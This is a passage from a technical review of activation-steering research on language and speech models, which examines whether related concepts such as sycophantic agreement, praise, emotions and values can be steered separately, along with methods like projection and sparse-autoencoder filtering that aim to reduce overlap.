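Each direction affects its own target more than the other behaviour, which a single agreement direction can't easily explain. The effects are small, however, even with a steering coefficient eight times as large as in the main experiment. Chance alone could change the rate of sycophantic agreement by about a point. Steering with a praise direction from another dataset changed neither rate by more than 0.2 points.

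The researchers also tested steering on SYCON-Bench, in which a user keeps pressing a false belief over several turns, using new directions computed from responses to the benchmark. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But the two directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10), so only one of the benchmark's two measures clearly separates the behaviours. Neither direction changed praise.

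There is good evidence that praise can be steered separately from agreement. The evidence for steering false agreement separately from genuine agreement is weaker and comes mainly from small effects on harder questions.

### Why one sycophancy vector can still work

Earlier researchers could steer sycophancy with a single vector, even though it may consist of several behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain this with a proof by Nora Belrose that a difference-in-means direction has a positive component along every direction that could linearly encode the labelled concept. They argue that this still holds when the labels mix different behaviours.

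Suppose false agreement has the direction (1, 0) and praise has the direction (0, 1). If half of the examples show false agreement and half show praise, their average direction is (0.5, 0.5). A push of length 1 in that direction moves an activation 0.71 units toward each behaviour, which is why the vector works for "sycophancy".

Conversely, a vector can reduce sycophancy without resembling the usual sycophancy vector. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. Vectors for selected critical roles reduced the model's preference for sycophantic answers 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, although their cosines with that vector were low. The paper notes that a low cosine shows that the directions are geometrically separate, but not that they work through different mechanisms. Without the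 steering results, the low cosines between praise and agreement would likewise be weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

### Angry, happy and surprised voices

Emotions in speech are a clearer case of failure. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, studied Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli ran 800 recordings of each emotion, by ten speakers, through the model as if Moshi itself were speaking. Kuli then subtracted the average activation for neutral recordings to get directions for angry, happy, sad and surprised speech.

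A linear probe at layer 24 classified the recordings as angry, happy or surprised with an accuracy of 0.68, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The test speakers weren't in the probe's training data, so it wasn't just recognising voices. The model's activations therefore contain information about which of the three emotions is present.

Steering mostly failed to use that information. Kuli made Moshi read 720 emotionally neutral sentences, so that only the delivery could change, and had a separate classifier score the emotion in the audio. The table gives the classifier's average probabilities.

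| Steering toward | Angry | Happy | Sad | Surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 16.3% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Angry | 17.7% | 32.8% | 3.2% | 8.4% |
| Happy | 0.7% | 48.1% | 5.7% | 27.6% |
| Sad | 0.8% | 3.7% | 65.0% | 1.5% |
| Surprised | 0.2% | 46.3% | 18.6% | 13.6% |

Steering Moshi toward surprise made its voice sound happy far more often than surprised. The happy direction produced twice as much surprise as the surprised direction. Only the sad direction mainly produced its intended emotion. When Moshi generated its own words, anger and surprise again scored well below happiness.

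The result for anger depends partly on the measure, because unsteered speech already had a happy score of 16.3%. Steering toward anger raised the angry score by 17.6 points and the happy score by 16.5, so the effect wasn't selective. Steering toward surprise raised the happy score by 30.0 points, more than twice the 13.2-point rise in the surprise score.

Four random vectors of the same length gave happy scores of 16 to 24%, close to the unsteered score, so general disturbance to the model doesn't explain the shift toward happiness.

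### Comparing an emotion with itself

Kuli attributes the failure to the angles between the directions. As a baseline, Kuli split the speakers into two groups of five and compared one group's directions with the other's.

| Emotion | Cosine with itself, other speakers | Cosine with surprised, other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Happy | 0.60 | 0.59 |

One group's angry direction is almost as similar to the other group's surprised direction as to its angry direction. For sad, the cosine between the two groups' directions is 0.58 higher than the cosine with the most similar other emotion.

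These cosines look moderate only because the speakers differ. If surprised directions agree across speakers about as well as angry ones, the earlier correction for noise gives a cosine of 0.60 / 0.65, or about 0.92, between angry and surprised. That is close to the figure for warmth and empathy in Qwen3-8B. The comparison requires only stored activations and can reveal a problem before anyone generates speech.

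The probe can succeed where steering fails because it can ignore what the three emotions share and rely on small differences between them. Steering adds the whole direction, including the shared part, which is probably general excitement because the direction was found by contrast with neutral speech. Projecting out the shared part helped with anger but not with surprise.

A smaller experiment on text found something similar. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) reports that complete vectors for different emotions produced identical output in Gemma 3 1B, while vectors limited to the most distinctive SAE features produced different continuations. This is weak evidence because Glover compared outputs on only four prompts in one small model.

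### How far the speech result generalises

Some of the failure comes from Moshi's limited ability to produce emotional speech. When Kuli passed real angry recordings through the model's audio output system, they kept only 40% of their original angry score. Steering toward anger reached 25% of the score for real speech, but 56% of the score this system can reproduce. Surprised recordings kept 77% of their score, so the audio system doesn't explain why the surprised direction worked so badly.

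The steered speech was also hard to understand. A speech recogniser got 24% of words wrong without steering, 32% with the angry direction and 72% with the surprised one. The classifier was trained on ordinary speech, so it may be unreliable on audio this distorted. It also gave real surprised speech a happy score of 18%, so it probably exaggerates the overlap between surprise and happiness somewhat. Exaggeration is less of a concern for anger, because real angry speech had a happy score of only 3%.

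The study has one author and covers one model, compressed to eight-bit numbers to run on a laptop. All the emotion scores come from one classifier, and no human listeners checked them. The study is good evidence that probe accuracy doesn't guarantee selective steering, but it can't establish that anger and happiness are inseparable in speech models generally.

### Emotions in image models

Emotions appear much easier to separate in models that describe images. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) computed directions for seven emotions from photographs. They contrasted the photographs for each emotion with photographs expressing contentment, which they considered a calm baseline.

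Deng and colleagues then tabulated how steering toward each emotion affected words for every emotion. Each direction mainly promoted words for its own emotion. Steering toward anger, disgust or fear had little effect on words for the other two, even though all three emotions are unpleasant. They conclude that the models represent these emotions along nearly perpendicular directions instead of grouping them as one negative emotion.

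Their measure may make the separation look cleaner than it is. A word's score is e raised to the change in its logit, the number from which the model calculates the word's probability. Suppose steering toward fear raises the logit for "fear" by 10 and the logit for "anger" by 5. The score would be about 22,000 for "fear" but only 148 for "anger", so the effect on anger would be almost invisible on an ordinary colour scale.

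The table also shows which emotion words become more likely, not the mood of the finished description. Steering could make "fear" more likely than "anger" and still produce a description that suggests both. In a separate test, steering produced the target emotion in 56 to 90% of descriptions at the best layer, depending on the model. That test counted only the target emotion, so it doesn't show how often others also appeared.

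### Topics and expert routing

Concepts can also interfere under steering methods that don't add a concept direction to the activations. Some language models contain many small networks called *experts*, and a component called a *router* selects a few of them for each token at each layer. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) steered Qwen3-30B-A3B by changing these selections.

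The researchers ran words for a concept, such as "prayer" and "scripture" for religion, through the model and recorded which expert the router ranked highest at each layer. The most common choices formed the concept's path. They then raised the router's scores for those experts in layers 16 to 31 while the model processed neutral prompts. To check that the effect wasn't just repetition of the words used to build the path, they built paths from Chinese words and measured the probability of English ones.

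Of nine concepts, religion and money had the strongest effects, and both effects were specific. The table gives the change in log-odds compared with a random path. A change of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Promoted path | Words for the same concept | Religion words |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | +2.59 | +2.59 |
| Money | +1.16 | not reported in the text |
| Law | +0.55 | +0.70 |
| Nature | −0.40 | +1.67 |

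Promoting the nature path multiplied the odds of religion words by about five and made nature words less likely. The law path raised religion words slightly more than law words. Athmaram and colleagues found that agreement between two concepts' paths didn't predict how much one affected the other, so experts shared with the religion path may not explain these results. Religion words may instead be easy to promote in this model, so many interventions raise them.

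These were changes in next-token probabilities, and they hardly affected the generated text. Promoting the money path made money words 3.6 times as likely as promoting a random path did, but money words still made up only about 1% of the words the model wrote. The result is therefore better evidence of how interference arises inside the model than of what users would notice.

### Side effects among 67 behaviours

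The largest table of cross-effects comes from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They computed difference-in-means directions for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, initiative and detecting harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. About 50 directions per model reliably changed their target behaviour. For each of these, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, and a language model rated every answer on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4.

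Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. On average, steering toward one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others. A typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. The number of side effects varied widely. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed nine.

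A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the whole table. Steering usually made answers either more elaborate or more terse, which changed initiative, depth of explanation and many other behaviours together. The main pattern in unsteered answers explained only 9 to 10% of the variance, so behaviours that normally occur together don't fully explain the steering pattern. Answer length can't fully explain it either, since it accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects.

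The cosine between two steering directions predicted these side effects poorly. It explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best of several alternative similarity measures explained 23%. One reason is that steering toward one concept can strengthen a second, while steering toward the second weakens the first. No symmetric measure can predict such a reversal. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Reversals occurred in 18 to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways.

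Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating what a push becomes as it passes through the layers. They used ordinary unsteered text to fit a matrix W that predicts activations in a later layer from those in an earlier one, and trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. If v is the steering direction, then

predicted side effect = (W v) · r

This method replaces the target behaviour's steering direction with the direction that represents the behaviour in a later layer, so the predicted effect of A on B can differ from that of B on A. The correlation between predicted and measured rankings was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. For the largest predicted effects, the method was correct 68 to 78% of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. The predictions can help in deciding which behaviours to check, but they are far too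 inaccurate to replace measuring the effects.

The study's main weakness is its judge, which is a language model. A second language model closely agreed with the judge's scores, but human raters reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of 15 prominent behaviours. Some apparent side effects could therefore come from how language models understand the behaviours rather than from steering.

### Traits, values and personas

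Steering vectors for different traits of AI agents can have even more similar effects. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. Every vector, including the one for deference, mainly increased autonomy and reduced deference. The effects below are in standard deviations.

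| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.52 | 1.29 |
| Risk calibration | 0.40 | 1.29 |

The vectors did change the agent's tool use in different ways, though. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user, and it never ran code. With the autonomy vector, 48% of its calls ran code, whereas with the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches. The choice of vector therefore affected how the agent acted more than whether it acted on its own.

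Researchers may want steering toward one human value to affect related values too. Psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. If steering made a model more benevolent but no more concerned for people in general, it might have captured only part of the concept of benevolence.

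*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for 20 values with this circle. In Qwen3.5-9B, the cosines between difference-in-means directions had a rank correlation with the theory's predictions of 0.46 in the base version and 0.24 after instruction tuning. Directions optimised to produce the desired answers steered toward their own targets about as well, but the cosines between them had almost no correlation with the predictions in either version.

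The researchers then steered toward each value and measured the model's preference for answers expressing the other 19. Difference-in-means and related methods tended to raise the preference for compatible values and lower it for opposing ones, but the changes from optimised directions showed little relation to the theory. Optimising for the target value alone therefore doesn't remove side effects and may make them harder to predict.

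However, "fall" is relative here, because Abootorabi and colleagues first subtracted the average effect of each direction and the average change in each value. If these averages were all 10 points, a 12-point rise in universalism would count as +2 and an 8-point rise in conformity as −2. The analysis can show that steering affects compatible values more than opposing ones, but not that it reduces the opposing ones.

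*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar result across two theories. It steered models from respect for authority toward care for others, then gave them a questionnaire on Schwartz's values. Related values moved in the predicted direction in 76% of 84 combinations of model and outcome, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Some of the outcomes combine others, so the 84 results aren't independent.

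Side effects on safety also vary by model. In the benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025), interventions for other purposes had the largest side effects on social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and on moral judgments. These effects exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B but were around 5% in the other models, while effects on reasoning stayed below 2%. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that vectors for personality traits can also affect whether models refuse harmful requests. This mostly made the models safer, except for sycophancy in a Llama model.

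### What separates the successes from the failures

One difference between the studies is their choice of examples. Vennemeyer and colleagues varied agreement, truth and praise independently, so no behaviour reliably predicted another. Kuli contrasted angry, happy and surprised recordings with neutral recordings, and all three emotions sounded more excited than the neutral ones. But a shared contrast doesn't always prevent separation. Deng and colleagues contrasted all seven emotions with contentment and still got mostly separate effects on emotion words.

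How selectively a concept can be steered also depends on the layer. Directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers of Qwen3-30B, and steering became selective only around layer 20. Kuli steered Moshi at layers 0, 8 and 24, with relative strengths of 1, 0.74 and 0.23. The steering was strongest at layer 0, where the probe was worst at distinguishing the three excited emotions (0.52 accuracy). In preliminary tests, this combination worked better than concentrating the steering at particular layers, but a combination chosen for the strength of the target emotion may not be the most selective.

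The measures are also very different. Emotion words are separate items in a model's vocabulary, so steering can make the word "fear" more likely without doing the same for "anger". A voice conveys emotion through features such as loudness, pitch and speed, which several emotions may change in the same way. Studies that measure individual words are therefore likely to find more selectivity than studies that judge a whole recording or answer.

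Whether related concepts can be steered separately probably depends mostly on the concepts themselves. Praise adds something to an answer that agreement doesn't need, and false agreement differs from genuine agreement in whether the claim is true. By contrast, angry, happy and surprised speech all involve more excitement. Persistence and risk-taking can both involve more initiative, and many of the behaviours studied by Ong and colleagues involve more elaborate answers. In these cases, the concepts differ in meaning but share a quality that steering can easily increase. If that quality makes up most of each direction, steering toward any of the concepts will mainly increase it.

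Researchers could test this explanation in speech by recording quiet and excited versions of anger, happiness and surprise, so that emotion and excitement vary independently, as agreement and truth did in the sycophancy study. If the resulting directions steered Moshi selectively, the problem would lie in the original recordings. If the new directions still produced a happy voice, the problem would more likely lie in the model.

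## Methods for reducing overlap

If the directions for warmth and empathy overlap, an obvious remedy is to remove the overlap from the steering vector, which requires subtracting a vector computed from empathy. Using matched stories and removing neutral-text components both take other unwanted content out of a direction, but they leave in what warmth shares with empathy, because warm and cold stories also differ in that shared content.

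### Projecting out a neighbour

Let a and b be the directions for warmth and empathy, each scaled to length 1, and let c be their cosine. We want a push p that moves an activation 1 unit along a and 0 units along b:

p · a = 1 and p · b = 0

Subtracting from a its projection on b leaves a − c b. The product of this vector with b is c − c = 0, as required. Its product with a is 1 − c², which is less than 1, so we divide by that amount:

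p = (a − c b) / (1 − c²)

Any other push that meets both conditions is p plus something perpendicular to both directions, which makes it longer. So p is the shortest push that works. The squared length of a − c b is 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c², which gives

length of p = √(1 − c²) / (1 − c²) = 1 / √(1 − c²)

| Pair | Cosine | Length of push needed | Movement toward target if the length stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
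| Warmth and a typical concept | 0.163 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Warmth and empathy | 0.943 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| Afraid and scared | 0.987 | 6.2 | 0.16 |

Projection costs almost nothing for a typical pair of concepts, but for warmth and empathy it triples the length of the push.

In the earlier example, where warmth is (4, 1, 0) and empathy is (4, 0, 1), p is about (0.5, 2.1, −2.0). This push mostly adds the part specific to warmth and subtracts the part specific to empathy, and a small increase in the shared part balances that subtraction. The movement along the empathy vector is exactly zero, but the text may still become more or less empathetic. If later layers detect empathy from the shared part alone, the push raises the detected amount by 0.5. If they detect it from the part specific to empathy alone, the push lowers that amount by 2.0, and the text becomes warm but callous.

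Projecting out several neighbours at once reduces this problem, because the subtraction is then spread over many specific parts. Suppose k neighbours all have cosine c with warmth and with one another, and have only one component in common. The push then has length 1 / √(1 − R²), where

R² = k c² / (1 + (k − 1) c)

The 67 concepts in the warmth-and-care family have an average cosine of 0.65 in Qwen3-8B. If every pair had that cosine, projecting out one neighbour would require a push of length 1.3, and projecting out all 66 would require only 1.7. In real families the cosines vary, and projecting out empathy alone already requires 3.0. The required length therefore depends much more on how close the nearest neighbour is than on how many neighbours there are.

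### What the longer push costs

A longer push disturbs the model more. If steering toward warmth works at a strength of 0.25, the version that holds empathy fixed needs 0.75 for the same effect. Scherbakov and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B repeated itself in up to 47% of its answers at a strength of only 0.5. If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, the result of Taimeskhanov and colleagues for small pushes implies that a push three times as long would do nine times the damage to the model's predictions, and one 6.2 times as long would do 39 times as much.

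Projection also magnifies errors in the estimated directions. Subtracting two nearly parallel vectors leaves a short vector but does not shrink their errors. If each estimate is off by 0.05, or about 3 degrees, in an unrelated direction, the difference between warmth and empathy is off by about 12 degrees, and the difference between afraid and scared by about 24.

With few examples, projection can fail unnoticed. If the true cosine between warmth and empathy is 0.943, vectors built from eight unmatched stories per pole have an apparent cosine of only about 0.40. The formula then gives a push of length 1.09, which seems small. But if the errors in the two vectors are independent, this push moves an activation 0.48 units along the true warmth direction and 0.42 along the true empathy direction, so almost all of the leak into empathy remains. With 500 matched pairs, the movements are 0.96 and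 0.04.

Adding more stories doesn't correct a bias that comes from the generators that wrote them. By the earlier estimate, about 7% of the squared length of a vector averaged over two generators still reflects the generators' habits. Subtracting the empathy vector from the warmth vector cancels these habits if they affect both concepts alike, but if they affect the two differently, the resulting error could be as long as the difference between the concepts. It would be easy to check which case is closer to the truth with the vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues built for each generator.

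### Removing the other forms of sycophancy

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested projection on sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. For each behaviour, they took the difference-in-means directions from all their datasets and computed a set of perpendicular directions spanning the same subspace. They then removed one behaviour's subspace from the activations and checked whether the other behaviours were still readable.

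In Qwen3-30B, removing the subspace for sycophantic agreement reduced the AUROC for detecting that behaviour to between 0.44 and 0.55, which is about chance. This drop shows little, because the score measures activations along the removed direction. The other behaviours remained detectable, which is more informative. Removing the praise subspace didn't affect the detection of either kind of agreement. Removing the subspace for genuine agreement made sycophantic agreement harder to detect in layers 1 to 10, but not in later layers. The pattern was the same in four other models.

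For steering, Vennemeyer and colleagues projected the subspaces of the other two behaviours out of the target direction. They measured all three behaviours to test for cross-effects, and steering in Qwen3-30B remained selective. They present the result as a graph without giving the numbers, so it is hard to judge how much projection weakened the target effect.

This was an easy case for projection because the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of only about 0.07 by layer 25. At that cosine, the push needs to be only 1.002 times as long as it would be without projection. In the early layers, where the cosine was about 0.99, it would need to be seven times as long. The experiment confirms that the separation in later layers is more than an accident of the chosen directions, but it doesn't show that projection can separate two concepts that overlap heavily in the layers where researchers steer.

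Projecting one direction out of the other also does not necessarily remove agreement in general. In the earlier toy model, the two directions could be perpendicular and still contain the same amount of agreement, so the projection would change nothing. To remove agreement itself, a researcher would have to project out a direction computed by contrasting all agreeing responses with all disagreeing ones.

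### Removing what angry, happy and surprised speech share

The speech model Moshi is a harder test, because steering it toward anger or surprise mostly made it sound happy. Kuli tried to correct this by removing the direction that the emotions share. To find it, Kuli scaled the angry, happy, sad and surprised directions to length 1 and computed the single direction that accounts for the largest share of their total squared length, which was 61 to 64% at the three steered layers. At layer 24, the cosine between this direction and those of the three excited emotions was 0.89 to 0.94 in absolute value, but only 0.245 for sad.

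Kuli then kept all, half, a quarter or none of each emotion's component along the shared direction, and rescaled every resulting vector to the same length so that the vectors differed in direction but not in steering strength. The table shows the average score for the intended emotion on 240 sentences, with the strongest competing emotion in brackets.

| Shared component kept | Toward angry | Toward happy | Toward surprised |
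|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.4% (happy 33.4%) | 50.3% (surprised 27.9%) | 13.9% (happy 41.4%) |
| Half | 28.8% (happy 16.2%) | 51.0% (surprised 17.5%) | 4.4% (happy 42.7%) |
| A quarter | 11.9% (happy 8.1%) | 53.4% (sad 9.2%) | 4.3% (sad 38.5%) |
| None | 1.6% (happy 4.0%) | 20.5% (sad 11.5%) | 3.1% (sad 38.9%) |

Removing half of the shared component worked well for anger. The happy score fell to 16.2%, about the same as in unsteered speech, while the angry score rose. The speech also became easier to understand, with 23% of words misrecognised instead of 32%. Removing all of the shared component left almost no anger. Steering toward happiness was most selective when three quarters was removed, so the best amount to remove depends on the emotion.

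Full removal overshoots for a geometric reason. Take three similar vectors and subtract their mean from each. The remainders w₁, w₂ and w₃ must add up to zero. If they all have length L, then

0 = |w₁ + w₂ + w₃|² = 3L² + 6L² × (average cosine)

and the average cosine is −0.5. Vectors that pointed in similar directions now partly oppose one another. Kuli removed the leading direction of four vectors instead of the mean of three, but sad contributes little to that direction, so the argument still roughly applies. The cosine between angry and happy went from +0.69 to −0.56.

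For steering, we also need the cosine between the modified angry push and the original happy direction. If angry and happy are equally aligned with the shared direction, Kuli's figures imply cosines of 0.69, 0.46, 0.18 and −0.25 for the four rows of the table. The happy score falls as the cosine falls. But angry speech is normally excited too, and removing the whole shared component removes that excitement from the push. Removing half of the shared component reduces its share of the angry vector's squared length from about 80% to about 50%. That seems to leave enough excitement for the voice to sound angry, but not so much that it sounds happy.

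Steering toward surprise got worse at every setting, and Kuli does not explain why. Perhaps the surprised direction contains little besides the shared component, so rescaling what is left after removing that component mostly magnifies error. The scores are also hard to trust, because the speech recogniser got 78 to 84% of the words wrong. Steering toward sadness barely changed, as expected, because the sad direction is almost perpendicular to the removed one.

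Kuli's experiment is the most useful test of projection on overlapping concepts because Kuli tried several amounts of projection and reported the strongest unintended emotion for each. The results suggest tuning the amount separately for each concept instead of removing everything by default.

### Filtering a direction with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder could in principle represent warmth, empathy and general friendliness as separate features. A researcher could then keep the features for warmth and discard the rest. Zhao and colleagues tried a version of this in May 2025, keeping the features that differed most between positive and negative examples.

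Their filter discards features that vary for reasons unrelated to the labels, such as topic, but it isn't designed to remove overlap between concepts. A feature for friendliness would differ greatly between warm and cold texts, so it would pass the filter for warmth. It would also pass the filter for empathy. The method also adds back the part of each activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so any overlap there remains.

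The evidence that filtering helps at all is weaker than the best results suggest. Those results, described earlier, take the best of four filter settings for each concept. Using the same setting for all six concepts in Llama-3.1-8B gives a smaller gain:

| Features kept, out of 131,072 | Average gain, difference-in-means | Average gain, linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 19.7 points | 17.3 points |
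| 1,000 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
| 2,000 | 21.7 | 14.0 |
| 5,000 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| 10,000 | 23.0 | 12.3 |

The gain is the increase in the share of answers that show the desired behaviour. Filtering raised this gain by at most 3.7 points on average for difference-in-means and lowered it at every setting for probes. Zhao and colleagues measured only the target behaviour, so their results can't show whether a filtered sycophancy direction has fewer side effects.

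To reduce overlap between warmth and empathy, a filter would keep only the features that distinguish warm texts from cold ones but not empathetic texts from indifferent ones. This resembles projection, but it lets people inspect the discarded features and decide whether they belong to empathy.

### Steering with a single feature

Steering with the direction of a single feature avoids averaging over examples, but the right feature can be hard to find. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with steering by single features chosen from published dictionaries. On questions about common misconceptions, steering with features related to truth lowered a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness by an average of 15.7% across three models. In Llama 3 8B, a political feature turned left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones only 0.2% of the time, compared with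 12% without steering. But a toxicity feature raised the share of safe answers from 74% to 92%, the best result of any method tested.

These uneven results may partly reflect how autoencoders divide concepts between features. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Warmth might become separate features for warm greetings, affectionate nicknames and kind letters, and steering with one would produce only that kind of warmth. In *feature absorption*, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. If a feature for grandmothers already includes warmth, the autoencoder can represent a warm grandmother without using its warmth feature. Turning down the warmth feature would then leave the grandmother as warm as before, and turning up the grandmother feature would also add warmth.

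Both problems arise because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features, not for matching human concepts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an important feature may be spread over several dictionary entries, which would explain some irregularities in their results.

Wang and colleagues scored single features only on the intended behaviour. Mueller and colleagues also measured unintended changes, which in their two small models added up to more than the intended change on average. A clear label on a dictionary feature is therefore a poor reason to expect that steering with it will change only the intended behaviour.

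### Extracting directions where attention is highest

Some directions steer badly because researchers computed them from the wrong activations. In February 2026, Davarmanesh and colleagues addressed this with a method based on *attention*, the weights that determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token. When a prompt tells the model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, for example, they treat attention to that instruction as a sign that the concept of fearing marriage is active.

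They apply the idea in three steps:

- At each layer, they take activations from whichever of the last few tokens pays the most attention to the instruction.
- They train the direction to predict the amount of attention in each prompt, instead of labelling every prompt with the instruction 1 and every other prompt 0. An instruction to act afraid of snakes should matter more to "What is your greatest fear?" than to a question about the colour of the sky.
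- They steer the layers where attention to the instruction is significantly higher than a random reshuffling of the data would produce.

The earlier method, which used the same token at every layer, successfully steered 49.3% of the 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. The best single choice of token would have raised this to 61.3%. Choosing a token for each layer by attention raised it to 78.2%, and the full method raised it to about 95%.

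Some failures therefore came from the extraction method, though they might have looked like limits of the model. Before concluding that two concepts can't be steered separately, researchers should check whether using a different token or layer changes the result.

The method doesn't directly reduce overlap, though. Attention to the instruction reflects everything in it, so directions for two different fears may still both include role-playing and fear in general. The main results count only whether the target concept appeared, so the rise to 95% doesn't show whether cross-effects shrank, stayed the same or grew.

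Choosing layers by how strongly they represent the concept has a similar limitation. In the sycophancy study, the early layers detected agreement well but couldn't distinguish the two kinds of agreement. To separate related concepts, a researcher would choose the layers where they differ most, which may not be the layers where either one is strongest.

### Choosing a direction for each input

A single average direction can also be wrong for individual inputs, so Wang and colleagues build several directions for each concept. At selected attention heads, they group the activations of positive examples into two to six clusters, do the same for negative examples, and pair each negative cluster with a positive one. Each direction is the difference between the centres of a pair, and they choose the pairing that makes the directions as similar as possible. During generation, one version uses the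 direction most closely aligned with the current activation, and another uses the direction from the pair containing the cluster nearest to that activation.

Across six models, the version that matches the activation's own direction raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers by an average of 34.2% compared with no steering. Li and colleagues' single-direction method raised it by 16.2%.

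Part of the improvement came from fewer uninformative answers. A model can answer every question "truthfully" by saying that it has no comment. In Llama 2 7B, 37% of answers were uninformative without steering, 45% with a single direction, and 15% with directions chosen for each input. Wang and colleagues suggest that truthful answers form several groups, including confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that one average direction can push all answers toward refusal. If so, some cross-effects come from averaging different ways of expressing a concept.

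The same argument could apply to warmth and empathy. In the earlier toy example, their average directions were identical, so no projection could separate them. But within letters alone or conversations alone, the cosine between their directions was 0.8, and projection would need a push only 1.67 times as long. Choosing directions for each input could make use of such differences, although pairing clusters to make their directions similar might also remove those differences.

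Wang and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B in a game where the model chooses between two ways of splitting money with a stranger. They steered it toward self-interest, competitiveness, dislike of inequality or concern for total welfare. Choosing the nearest cluster raised the score for total welfare from 0.086 to 0.527, compared with 0.461 for a single direction. For dislike of inequality, it did no better than the single direction (0.561 against 0.567). These related traits gave them a good opportunity to measure overlap, but they report each vector's effect only on its own trait. Steering toward one trait could also have a large effect on another, since a competitive player and a selfish one will often choose the same split. Researchers could probably estimate these effects from the choices already recorded.

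### Steering only when it is needed

Conditional steering controls when to apply a steering direction without changing the direction itself. CAST, an earlier method, steers the model only if its activations meet a learned condition. *AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models that answer questions about images. If a picture shows several men, "What is the man holding?" is ambiguous, and the model should ask which man is meant or describe what each one is holding. If there is only one man, it should answer directly.

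Prompting and steering together produced this cautious behaviour on 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but also on 66.3% of clear ones. Riedler and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to detect ambiguity from activations at the end of the prompt. The classifier's output determined the direction of steering, toward caution for questions classified as ambiguous and away from it for the others. Cautious behaviour fell to 73.6% on ambiguous questions and 17.0% on clear ones, and the share of questions that the models handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%.

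The classifier's accuracy limits how well this method can work. On one of the two datasets, the classifier was right 77.2% of the time, and 72 to 95.5% of the remaining behavioural errors, depending on the model, coincided with its mistakes. On the other dataset, it was right 93.8% of the time, and most errors occurred even though the push had the correct sign.

Riedler and colleagues measured unwanted use of the target behaviour, not changes in related behaviours. Conditional steering would reduce those changes only by making them less frequent. Suppose a company wants warmer replies to complaints, which make up 20% of the messages it receives, and steering raises warmth by 40 points and empathy by 30. Steering only the replies to complaints lowers the average rise in empathy across all replies from 30 points to 6, but the replies to complaints still become 30 points more empathetic.

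Turning steering off in some situations can be enough if the side effect is harmful only in those situations. For example, steering toward warmth might also increase flattery, which might be harmless in small talk but dangerous in medical advice. A classifier could turn steering off for medical questions. This doesn't help someone who needs warmth without flattery in the same answer.

### Controlling angle and length

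Adding a vector turns an activation toward the concept and usually lengthens it. Aparin and Gaintseva separated these two effects in June 2026. Let r be the activation's original length, s the concept direction scaled to length 1, and v the direction of the part of the activation perpendicular to s. The steered activation is

y = β × r × (γ s + √(1 − γ²) v)

The parameter γ sets the cosine between the activation and the concept direction, and β sets the activation's new length relative to its old one. Every token's activation ends up with the same cosine, whereas adding a fixed vector turns some activations further than others.

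The formula suggests why keeping an activation's original length can do harm. If the activation starts out perpendicular to the concept and γ is 0.7, the rest of its content shrinks to √(1 − 0.49), or 71%, of its original size. Setting β to 1.2, which gave the best predictions of ordinary text at this γ, raises this to 86%. Aparin and Gaintseva similarly propose that strong steering at a fixed length leaves less room for other information. Moderate lengthening reduced *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of up to 1.8 without changing the steering effect much.

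They measured the target concept, perplexity and performance on a general-knowledge test, but their main comparisons don't include related concepts. Geometry suggests that controlling the angle won't protect neighbours by itself. After steering toward warmth, the activation's cosine with the empathy direction b is

γ c + √(1 − γ²) (v · b)

If the warmth and empathy directions have a cosine similarity of c = 0.943, and steering sets the activation's cosine similarity with warmth to γ = 0.7, then its cosine similarity with empathy must lie between 0.42 and 0.90, whatever the activation was before. Setting the angle to warmth precisely therefore also forces the activation to point partly toward empathy.

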